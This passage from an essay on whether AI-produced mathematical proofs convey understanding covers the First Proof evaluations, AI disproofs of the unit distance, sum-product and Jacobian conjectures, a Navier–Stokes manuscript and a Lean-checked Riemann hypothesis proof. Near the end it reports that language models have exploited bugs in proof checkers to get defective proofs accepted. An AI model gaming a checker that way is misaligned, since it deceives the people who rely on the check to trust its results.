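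The suggestion is less convincing as an explanation of emphasis. Research papers usually skip routine steps and dwell on new ones, so a model that imitated them would have the opposite fault. Such papers rarely include proofs of statements that no mathematician would bother to prove, but Moonshot wrote them. Textbooks spell out routine steps, but they also tend to take care over the difficult ones.

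Some of the detail may come from the instructions. OpenAI prompted ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to prove or carefully cite every intermediate statement and to arrange the argument in lemmas and theorems, but not to identify the important step. Grading proofs for completeness during training, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, would encourage the same habit, although First Proof did not test the effects of any particular reward.

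Some of the glossed-over steps were mathematical failures rather than poor exposition. Moonshot's rejected solution to Problem 3 relied on two lemmas that it attributed to the literature. Neither seems to be in the cited sources, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of them. A system that cannot prove the crucial step will leave a gap there, however often similar steps occur in its training text. The batch cannot show whether gaps arise because steps are rare in that text or because they are hard, since the organizers chose problems that needed nonstandard insight and that leading models had failed to solve. A better test would use steps that are rare but easy, or common but hard.

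Systems can also get past a difficulty by persistence. Mohammed Abouzaid, another organizer, told Scientific American that one system had carried out a strategy that the problem's authors knew about but had found too tedious to pursue. They had looked for a better idea instead.

### Separate marks in the third batch

For the third batch, published on 14 October 2026, thirty experts separately scored correctness, exposition and attribution, so bad writing could lower a solution's marks even if the mathematics was right. This was the most important change for the study of explanation. The problems were again unpublished, with human proofs of up to 12 pages.

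Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a proof with an average of 0.5 or more counted as correct. First Proof introduced negative scores to discourage systems from submitting doubtful answers. If a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, submitting a proof raises the expected score only when the proof is more likely right than wrong.

First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the five systems and their models. The correctness results below come from the official report, as quoted in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

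| System | Models used | Correct solutions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and three others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege declined to answer five problems and was right on three of the five it attempted. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. Humanize was the only entrant built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and all its submissions contained major errors.

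The other marks were lower for the two leading systems. First Proof (2026) reports that the referees found the citations adequate in 7 of ProofCouncil's 10 solutions and 4 of GPT-6 Astra's. Some of these solutions may have been incorrect, so at most seven of ProofCouncil's nine correct solutions (78 per cent) and four of Astra's seven (57 per cent) had adequate citations.

A third of ProofCouncil's ten responses, or about three, received a negative average score for exposition. Nine of the ten were correct, so at least two correct solutions must have had negative exposition scores. At most seven of the nine, or 78 per cent, can have earned full marks for exposition, and the true share is probably lower because a positive score can still fall short of full marks. First Proof describes exposition as generally weak across the systems, with ProofCouncil as the leading example.

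These scores are evidence that a research proof can be correct without being clearly written, even when it comes from a system that solves nearly every problem. They are weaker evidence about explanation, because First Proof defines exposition as whether a solution is clearly written. ProofCouncil's band of six triangles might have scored badly by that standard because it had no drawing and its argument took work to disentangle, even though it contained the more interesting idea.

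### Comparing systems and batches

Ten problems are too few to rank closely matched systems. If two systems each had an 80 per cent chance of solving every problem, their totals would differ by two or more about 39 per cent of the time, so ProofCouncil's lead over Astra could easily be luck. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) calls First Proof probably the most comprehensive picture available to research mathematicians, but says it has not run long enough for meaningful extrapolation.

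The batches cannot simply be pooled either. First Proof counts two more correct answers in the third batch than in the second for both ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model. But the models and the problems had changed, longer human proofs were permitted, and numerical scores with penalties had replaced the four verdicts. First Proof also reports that frontier models cite the literature substantially better than before. This is plausible, but a referee who lists citation faults and one who scores attribution on a scale may apply different standards.

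Training alone does not explain the differences between systems. ProofCouncil, MerLean and OpenAI's entry all used GPT-6 Astra, yet they solved nine, four and seven problems respectively. A harness can evidently help or hurt, and the other models it calls may matter too. ProofCouncil also had adequate citations in three more solutions than OpenAI's entry, which suggests that some of the weakness in attribution comes from how people use a model and can be reduced without retraining it. However, ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for OpenAI's.

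## AI results from which mathematicians drew new ideas

Every problem in First Proof already had a human proof, so the referees did not need the solutions they marked. When an AI system settles an open question, mathematicians who want to extend the result have to start from the system's solution, and their next results show whether they learned anything from it. The best documented case is a problem about points in the plane.

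### Erdős's unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. With unit spacing, a row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n, but Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* works through small cases. With a spacing of 1/5, a point well inside the grid is one unit from 12 others, because 25 = 0² + 5² = 3² + 4². With a spacing of 1/√65, it is one unit from 16, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7².

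The number 16 comes from factoring. The Gaussian integer a + bi represents a step of a to the right and b upwards, and its squared length is (a + bi)(a − bi). Among the Gaussian integers, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a step of squared length 65, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i. There are four ways to choose the factors, and quarter turns make four steps from each product, for a total of 16. Including the prime 17 = (4 + i)(4 − i) doubles this to 32, but the grid then needs about 17 times as many points to make room for the longer steps. Each further doubling needs a larger prime, so it multiplies the number of points by more than the last.

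For Erdős's best grids, the number of pairs grows like n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C, so the exponent falls slowly towards 1. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. If he was right, for any fixed δ above zero, no sufficiently large set of n points has as many as n^(1 + δ) pairs. The best known upper bound, from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ and infinitely many n, the model constructed sets with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs.

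It replaced the Gaussian integers with the integers of larger number fields. A number field contains the fractions and the roots of some polynomial, and its degree D is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its elements. The field of numbers a + bi has degree 2, and the field of numbers a + bi + c√3 + di√3 has degree 4. A prime can split into more factors in a larger field. For example, 13 has two prime factors among the Gaussian integers but four in the degree-4 field. These four form two pairs, so there are four ways to choose one factor from each pair.

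The mathematician Terence Tao gives a rough calculation on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026). Suppose t primes, each of size about T, split as far as they can in a field of degree D. Choosing factors then produces about 2^(Dt/2) steps, and making room for them takes about n = T^(Dt/2) points. The number of pairs is roughly

n · 2^(Dt/2) = n^(1 + log 2/log T).

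Erdős kept D fixed and used more and more primes, which makes T grow and the exponent fall towards 1. OpenAI's model instead fixed the primes and let D grow, so T and the exponent stay constant. For primes near 100, the formula gives an exponent of 1.15.

The true exponent is much smaller because the formula ignores two losses. Factorization may not be unique in a larger field, which makes some choices of factors unusable, and fewer integers may fit into a region of given size. To find fields of ever higher degree in which both losses stay small, the model used a theory of towers of number fields that Golod and Shafarevich published in 1964.

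The integers of such a field form a regular grid in D dimensions, and each grid point has D/2 complex coordinates. The construction maps the grid to the plane by keeping only one of these coordinates. The model used a kind of field in which a step of length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them, so each of these steps still joins points one unit apart in the plane.

### The idea in the model's own text

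At OpenAI's request, nine mathematicians checked the proof and wrote about it. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a simplified proof and a personal comment from each of them. They identify the growing degree of the fields as the new ingredient. Others had already counted numbers of size 1 in a fixed field, and had used towers of fields to build codes and sphere packings.

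Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains why people had missed the idea. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to choose some other fixed field and take more and more of its integers. This gives exactly Erdős's bound whichever field is chosen, so the calculation gives no reason to think that the field matters or that a sequence of fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree increase, but found it "very scary" because such attempts take a long time and often fail.

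This idea appears in the model's chain of thought, which OpenAI released in abridged form. The model wrote that the best arrangements may need coordinates of enormous algebraic degree, and that the degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Arul Shankar reports that the model ran quickly through a vast range of ideas until it reached the crucial one, and then worked methodically. In this case the model both used the structure and described it, though no one had asked for an explanation.

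The finished text is weaker evidence about how the model writes, because the model produced the mathematics in one go and people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Shankar found the text "quite well written up". Melanie Matchett Wood complains that the paper fails to cite closely related earlier work, a fault First Proof's referees also found in the solutions about Möbius bands.

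The mathematicians also understood the proof well enough to simplify it and improve its bound. The model's proof used many primes, once each, and had to make all of them split while keeping the losses small. Sawin saw that a single prime is enough if it is used many times, and the simplified proof uses the prime 101. The exponent in that version is only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin raised it to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), and Tao's July post gives the record as 1.0358.

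Tao's post also relates the construction to others. Someone using Anthropic's Mythos model had found a weaker version that needs less number theory. It builds its fields from square roots of primes and gives n^(1 + c/log log log n) pairs. Erdős increased the number of primes, OpenAI's model increased the degree, and the Mythos construction increases both together. Tao remarks that the Mythos version could easily have come first, as a natural step from Erdős's grid, and that someone might then have improved it to reach OpenAI's result. The comparison, which relies partly on a second AI system's work, makes the theorem look less like a trick.

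Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, asked whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry better and answered with "a moderated yes". The result shows that number theory has more to contribute to such questions than people had suspected, but it introduces none of the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

### Sums and products

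One week after OpenAI's announcement, four mathematicians used the same idea to disprove another conjecture, the sum-product conjecture, which Erdős published in 1976. It states that adding and multiplying the members of a large set of n numbers in pairs must give close to n² different sums or close to n² different products. "Close" means that the larger count, written as a power of n, has an exponent that tends to 2 as n grows. The numbers from 1 to 10 give 19 sums and 42 products, and the first ten powers of 2 give 55 sums and 19 products.

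In *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) constructed arbitrarily large sets of n real numbers that have at most n^(2 − c) distinct pairwise sums and at most n^(2 − c) distinct pairwise products, for a fixed c > 0. They also sketched an argument that c can be at least 0.00000087.

Bloom and colleagues started from an older example by Antal Balog and Trevor Wooley, which multiplies a run of whole numbers by a geometric progression such as 1, 2, 4, 8. The run keeps the number of sums down and the progression keeps the number of products down, but the reduction is too small to refute the conjecture. Bloom and colleagues moved the example into a number field of degree d, replacing the run with a d-dimensional box of the field's integers and the progression with a box of units, which are integers whose reciprocals are also integers, such as 1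 + √2. The number of products is then at most n²/2ᵈ. Since n grows only like a constant raised to the power d, dividing by 2ᵈ amounts to dividing by a fixed power of n. As with unit distances, the small reduction in each dimension multiplies across many dimensions, and here it becomes large enough to refute the conjecture.

Bloom and colleagues say that OpenAI's counterexample inspired them to look again at fields of large degree. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board early on, but report that the main ideas were almost entirely human. The exception is a lemma showing that units cannot crowd together, where the model suggested replacing a more complicated published result with a few lines of elementary algebra.

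This comes close to a successful transfer test, since people who had read one proof solved a related problem that the proof did not address. But Bloom and Sawin were not typical readers, because both had helped write the companion paper and so had worked through the simplified proof as well as the model's. There was also no comparison group that had read only the model's proof.

Others have since shown more exactly what the counterexample depends on. *More sum-product type counterexamples* (2026) applies similar ideas to variants of the problem. *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (2026) proves that constructions of this type cannot violate the conjecture within a single number field, so they need number fields of growing degree. The conjecture remains open for whole numbers, the case that interested Erdős most.

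### Erdős problem 1196

A third result began with a model's output and led to a method that settles several problems. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another, as with the primes or the numbers from 51 to 100. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi considered the sum of 1/(n log n) over all members n of a primitive set. They conjectured that if every member is at least x, the sum is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows.

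One way to see why is to imagine a random chain of numbers. The chain starts from an enormous number, chosen at random in a suitable way, and each step divides the current number by one of its prime-power divisors. From 12, for instance, the chain can divide by 2, 4 or 3. The probabilities of these choices are log 2, log 2 and log 3, each divided by log 12, and they add up to 1 because 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. Number theorists call the logarithms in the numerators von Mangoldt weights.

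Every number in the chain divides all the numbers before it, so the chain can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities that the chain contains each member therefore add up to at most 1. For a large number n, this probability is close to 1/(n log n), which gives the conjecture.

This argument proves the result and also explains it, by showing that the bound is 1 because it is a total probability. Lange would presumably agree, because the bound of 1 is what stands out in the theorem. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, say that output from GPT-5.4 Pro suggested the method, and that mathematicians seem to have overlooked it since a 1935 paper by Erdős. They also use it to prove a second conjecture from 1966, on chains of divisors, and to give a short proof of an older conjecture about primitive sets.

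On his blog What's new (2026), Tao, a co-author, describes the paper as an effort to "digest and document" a flurry of developments. The word "suggested" leaves it unclear how much of the probabilistic picture came from the model's text and how much from the mathematicians.

### The Jacobian conjecture

In July the model's user published a formula for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939, without an explanation. The formula is a polynomial map, which takes a point (x, y, z) to three new numbers, each a polynomial in x, y and z. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point, and where it is not zero, the map can be undone locally. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first one everywhere. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*,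 on What's new, Tao summarizes the conjecture as the claim that local invertibility implies global invertibility.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in a casual post on X, which Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* quotes in its title. He had found it with the company's Claude Fable 5. The map takes (x, y, z) to (a, b, c), where

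a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) notes that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Checking these facts takes only school algebra and a little calculus, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the map in the proof assistant Isabelle within a day. The disproof is complete, but it gives no hint of why such a map exists.

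Some more algebra brings out the reason. Wherever x is not zero, set p = y + 1/x. Substituting the three formulas then shows that

cp³ − 2p² + bp − 2a = 0,

and that the slope of the left-hand side at p is 2/x. To find the points that go to a given (a, b, c), one can therefore solve this cubic equation for p, get x from the slope, and work out y and z from those. A cubic usually has three roots in the complex numbers, so three points usually go to the same place. For (−1/4, 0, 0) the equation shrinks to −2p² + 1/2 = 0. Its roots, 1/2 and −1/2, give x = −1 and x = 1, and the third point has x = 0, where the substitution does not apply.

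The cubic also explains why the map looks invertible near any one point. If a, b and c change slightly, a root where the cubic has non-zero slope moves only slightly, so one can follow each of the three points separately. But a, b and c alone do not determine which of the three roots they came from.

This algebra can be pictured geometrically. For a fixed c, each value of p gives a straight line in the plane of a and b, and all these lines are tangent to one curve. A typical point lies on three of the tangents. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) credits Speyer with the picture of a map that sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve, which Speyer explained within days of the announcement. Gao built on it to find counterexamples in every dimension above two, including maps that send as many points as one likes to a typical image. The two-dimensional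 case is still open. Gao says the main idea and framework are his own and that Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs and the writing.

*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) reaches such a map by a different method. If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, none of its component polynomials can factor, but in Alpöge's map, c factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). The paper therefore starts from a polynomial that factors and looks for two others that make the determinant constant. A student could follow this method without knowing about the tangent lines.

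The structure behind the counterexample is clear and people have reused it, so it was a rich source of ideas. It is unclear whether Claude Fable 5 relied on that structure, because Alpöge posted the map without the reasoning that led to it. Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, adds that an OpenAI model independently found essentially the same counterexample, and that language models helped the people who tried to explain the map. Models may therefore be able to bring out such structure when asked, even if their first answer leaves it out.

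FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, made structure easier to find because its output was programs. A language model wrote short programs to construct mathematical objects, another program scored the results, and the best attempts went back to the model as examples. One target was large cap sets, which are collections of points with no three in a line, in a grid where each coordinate takes three values. When the researchers read one successful program, they noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically. They then searched only among arrangements with that symmetry and found better ones. A short program cannot list thousands of points one by one, so it has to build a large object from some pattern, which a reader can look for. Readers could also look for a pattern in Alpöge's three short formulas, although seeing the cubic in them took more work.

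### The cycle double cover conjecture

The other famous conjecture resolved in July concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. The conjecture is that every finite graph without a bridge has a collection of cycles, or closed routes, that together use every edge exactly twice. A bridge is an edge whose removal would cut the network in two. No cycle contains a bridge, so a graph with a bridge cannot have such a collection. The edges of a cube form a graph that does have one, because each edge borders two of the six square faces.

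An OpenAI model proved that the cycles exist. Boldt describes the proof as short, based on earlier work, and dependent on one new trick. He doesn't describe the trick, so it is unclear whether it explains why the cycles exist or only gets the proof past an obstacle. He also doesn't mention any other theorem that the trick has helped to prove. This case is therefore weaker evidence than the others that AI systems explain why mathematics is true.

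The role of the people involved is also unclear. OpenAI published the two-page prompt, and Boldt thinks experts who knew the conjecture's pitfalls must have written it. It called for independent agents to try different approaches and for others to look for faults in their work. Some of the insight could have come from those instructions.

OpenAI also released a Lean formalization, and *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes another, 5,713 lines long, that an automated system produced. The length of a formal proof is a poor guide to the simplicity of the idea. For the unit distance theorem, the same system produced a proof of 14,831 lines and a rival system produced one of about 33,000, although both assumed the same two results from the literature.

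### Which results become well known

People know about these cases because they were fruitful. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, points out that the best autonomous results have come from "trawling through entire problem lists" and solving some of them. OpenAI found the unit distance proof while testing its model on a collection of Erdős's problems. Understanding AI reports that two days later Google announced solutions to nine open Erdős problems, including two that had been open for more than 50 years, and that these solutions attracted much less attention. Wood adds that people can't tell from a success how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong.

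Short proofs also have an advantage. Victor Wang says that checking the unit distance proof went fairly smoothly because the simplified argument takes only a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to examine a longer one. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, suggests judging the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, he and Sawin arrived at something like this:

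- Look for a counterexample.
- Generalize Erdős's grid.
- Let the degree of the number field grow while the primes stay bounded.

An expert might need more hints than these, but Gowers thinks the whole series would still be fairly short. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma got the publicly available GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture with one small hint, which fits Gowers's estimate. Gowers guesses that an expert would need many more hints for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated proof about distinct distances, a related Erdős problem. He calls all this speculation. But if AI systems currently do best on problems that need few hints, their successes will also tend to be easy to digest, and a longer machine proof could be much harder to learn from.

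Whether mathematicians draw new ideas from a result also depends on the kind of result. Counterexamples disproved the unit distance, sum-product and Jacobian conjectures, and a counterexample gives mathematicians an object to examine, simplify and vary. A proof that something holds in every case may not. Gowers first thought that OpenAI's model had proved the unit distance conjecture, and was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it, because a proof would have seemed to require a major new idea.

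These results were productive partly because experts spent time on them. Wood believes that if the same group had spent as much time looking for a counterexample as they spent studying the model's, they would have found one. Nobody had a reason to assemble the group until a model produced a claimed counterexample. Some of the new understanding may therefore have come from learning that the conjecture was false and roughly which field to look in, rather than from the text of the proof. To separate the two, one could tell one group of mathematicians only the answer and the field, and give another group the full machine proof.

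## AI results accepted or claimed before they were understood

Mathematicians learned most quickly from AI results that had short proofs, or formulas that anyone could check. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow. Two weeks later, few mathematicians doubted the result, but several said the proof had taught them very little.

### The Navier–Stokes manuscript

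The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous rather than as separate molecules. Since the 1930s mathematicians have wondered whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official problem has four versions, and settling any one is enough. In versions A and B, flows stay smooth, while in C and D, some flow breaks down under a smooth outside force.

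OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces a proof of C and D, the versions of the problem that allow an outside force. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people who speak of the Navier–Stokes problem mean the versions without an outside force, which remain open. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

According to the theorem, for every viscosity there is a smooth force, acting only in a bounded region and for a limited time, that drives a fluid from rest to a singularity. The flow stays smooth until time 1, and its energy stays bounded. The difficulty is keeping the force smooth. One can take a flow that speeds up without limit, put it into the equations and define the force as whatever is left over, but that force normally grows without limit too, so the singularity is built into the force. In OpenAI's construction, the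 huge terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum and viscosity cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

At the centre of the flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, set out its proportions. Write s for the time left before the singularity. The core's radius shrinks like s^(1/2) and its length like s^(1/2 − h), while its speed grows at most like s^(−1/2 − h), where h is a positive number below 1/100. The energy in the core is proportional to radius² × length × speed², which is at most

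s · s^(1/2 − h) · s^(−1 − 2h) = s^(1/2 − 3h).

The last exponent is positive, so the core's energy falls to zero even as its speed goes to infinity. If the time left shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the speed can rise about a hundredfold while the core's energy drops to about 1 per cent of what it was.

OpenAI used an internal model that was still in training. About 10,000 agents, copies of the model that could run code and message each other, found the proof about 88 hours after the first one started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce a Lean formalization, which is 616,000 lines long according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026).

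### What the first readers learned

In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper does not explain which parts are important, which are routine or how the idea might be useful elsewhere. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called the paper terribly written, but his opinion carries less weight because he had been working on the same problem and is in a dispute with OpenAI over it.

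The complaints are milder than NPR's headline. OpenAI's announcement described the stretching vortex and the cancellation in a few plain sentences, so readers knew in outline what happens. But they could not easily tell from the paper how the cancellation arises or which features of the construction it depends on.

Constantin and colleagues answered part of the second question within the month. They picked out two features: the bounds on size and speed given above, and the exact axisymmetry of the flow in the core, which means that rotating it about its axis changes nothing. They then asked what would happen if the force were real analytic, which means that power series describe it. The values of an analytic function in any small ball determine it everywhere else, so an analytic force that is zero throughout a small ball is zero everywhere, which need not be true of a smooth force.

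The argument starts from a classical theorem that an analytic force makes the flow analytic too, at every moment before the singularity. The difference between the flow and a rotated copy is then also analytic. Since the core is axisymmetric, this difference is zero there, so it is zero everywhere and the whole flow near the singular point is axisymmetric. The paper mainly proves that an axisymmetric flow with bounds of this kind cannot become singular. A singularity with these two features therefore needs a non-analytic force. A force of zero is analytic, so no construction with both features can settle the versions of the problem without a force.

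Constantin and colleagues also show that the non-axisymmetric part of the flow must become rougher without limit. If that part and its first three derivatives stayed bounded, no singularity would form, even under a non-analytic force. The singularity therefore depends on irregular motion outside the core as well as on the tidy vortex that OpenAI's announcement described.

This is progress by the working definition of an explanatory proof, because readers can now say something about what the result depends on and where the method stops. But three specialists had to find the features themselves, and they collected the relevant statements from the manuscript in an appendix. They do not claim to have verified the construction.

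In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), Lei and Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University, offer a "readable and accessible version" of the part of the proof that builds the vortex. They claim no original contribution, though they add a simpler linear model that makes the inner core easier to understand. Their account also makes the plan of the proof clear. The first step builds an approximate flow, which satisfies the equations except for two error terms. One fades faster than any power of the time left before the blowup, so it can become part of the force. The other, in a ring-shaped region around the core, is too large to treat the same way. The second step removes it with rapidly oscillating pulses. These can have a lasting effect on the slower flow because the equations contain products of velocities, and the square of an oscillation can have a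 nonzero average even when the oscillation averages to zero. Lei and Ren treat this step in a companion paper from November, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026).

Part I alone runs to about 180 pages, more than OpenAI's whole manuscript. This suggests that the original was difficult partly because it left things out and partly because of the problem itself. A proof of this kind needs many estimates, however well it is written.

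### The paper and the Lean code

Mathematicians accept the theorem mainly because the Lean code compiles. But Lean has not checked the argument in the paper, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*.

The polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Researchers wrote a deliberately faulty proof of this school-level result, which factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That is wrong, since at x = 0 the product is −1 but p(0) is 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who learned only that the code compiled would have thought the original argument was sound.

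They then compared two passages of the Navier–Stokes paper with the closest Lean code. The first is a bound on the solution of a simpler equation, whose right-hand side is a given function F. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F and the code uses m + 5. The paper breaks F into waves. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave of frequency k has size at most about 1/|k|^(m + 4). Solving the equation can multiply this bound by |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by |k|^m, which leaves 1/|k|³. In two dimensions these terms have a finite sum, so four extra derivatives are enough. The code arranges the estimate differently and ends with 1/|k|⁴, which decays faster than it needs to.

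The second passage bounds the effect of pressure in a proof that two solutions must be the same. The Lean code proves a different inequality by a different method. Its bound involves the gradient of the velocity, which does not appear in the paper's version.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. These differences are not alarming in themselves, since a person turning the paper into Lean might well have made similar changes for convenience. But an AI system uses the written proof only as a guide and revises its code until Lean accepts it. Any valid proof of the theorem ends the search, just as any valid proof would earn a correctness reward. If the written proof contains a mistake, the system succeeds by finding another argument.

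Anyone who wants to know why the theorem is true has to read the paper, but Lean did not check the paper's version of the proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

### The October manuscripts

In August OpenAI published ten results from an early version of Astra. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that people used the same model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and that each came with the model's narration of its thinking. The company hoped that mathematicians would place the results in context and "bring the ideas behind them to life".

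On 6 October OpenAI released a much larger set of 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science (2026) reports that the company had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9 per cent of them led to a published family. Each result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to Business Standard, OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing it used and statistics on how many problems it had attempted.

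The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others to repair proofs, correct arguments or clarify conditions. These 17 manuscripts make up about 2 per cent of the release, but the figure is a poor guide to how many errors remain, since specialists had hardly begun to read. About 42 per cent of the main results in the remaining 719 manuscripts had a Lean formalization. Melissa Lee of Monash University gives the number as 300 in Information Age (2026). For the other 58 per cent, readers had neither a referee's report nor a formal check.

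Lee also describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved and tried to read the paper. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have sent it "straight into the bin". Other reactions she quotes range from calling the release the most significant moment in mathematical history to calling it a pile of turd. These anecdotes show that some of the papers were unreadable to the experts who most wanted to read them, but not how many, because the manuscripts were not chosen at random.

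Even good papers would be hard to absorb at this rate. If one specialist needed a week for each manuscript, reading all 719 would take almost 14 years. Several hundred specialists could split the reading and spend only a few weeks each, but somebody would have to persuade them to do it. Lee asks who should do this work.

OpenAI told readers to expect better citations, exposition and presentation in future releases. Its next announcement, on 26 October, was at most a partial step towards openness. The company released the model's output for two results: a proof in every dimension of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns turning a needle in as little space as possible, and a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. It withheld a third, a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically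 well defined. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that this proof is correct before releasing it. Hindustan Times reports that at a meeting of mathematicians at the Royal Society three days later, many speakers and guests complained of almost impenetrable papers. Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in Lean at Imperial College London, said that the companies were doing only one part of the job.

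Dongryul Kim, a young number theorist in London, found in October that a proof by OpenAI was directly relevant to his research. It made his work simpler, but he could not find an intelligible reason for the result. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti, summarizing a report in the Financial Times, quotes him as glad that somebody had solved the problem but unsure whether anyone understood the proof even then. Kim can apply the theorem wherever its conditions hold. But researchers often need to change a theorem's conditions, and without knowing why this one is true, he has little guidance about whether it would still hold.

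### The Riemann hypothesis

Kim's position may soon be common in number theory. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that every point where the zeta function equals zero, apart from the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. This would imply that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had posted the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, released a proof of it that he had found with Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page note but no paper. Reading the Lean at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

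The next day the organization that develops Lean and the group behind Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, jointly certified the statement and the proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions behind the checks:

- Does the formal statement match the hypothesis?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

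The last of these is a serious question because, as Boldt points out, language models have found bugs in proof checkers and used them to get defective proofs accepted. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the reviewers therefore ran several independent checkers. Two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a wrong proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in versions written in other languages. The evidence that the hypothesis is true is therefore very strong. Alpöge also claims the generalized Riemann hypothesis, on which many other theorems depend, but the certificate covers only the classical one.

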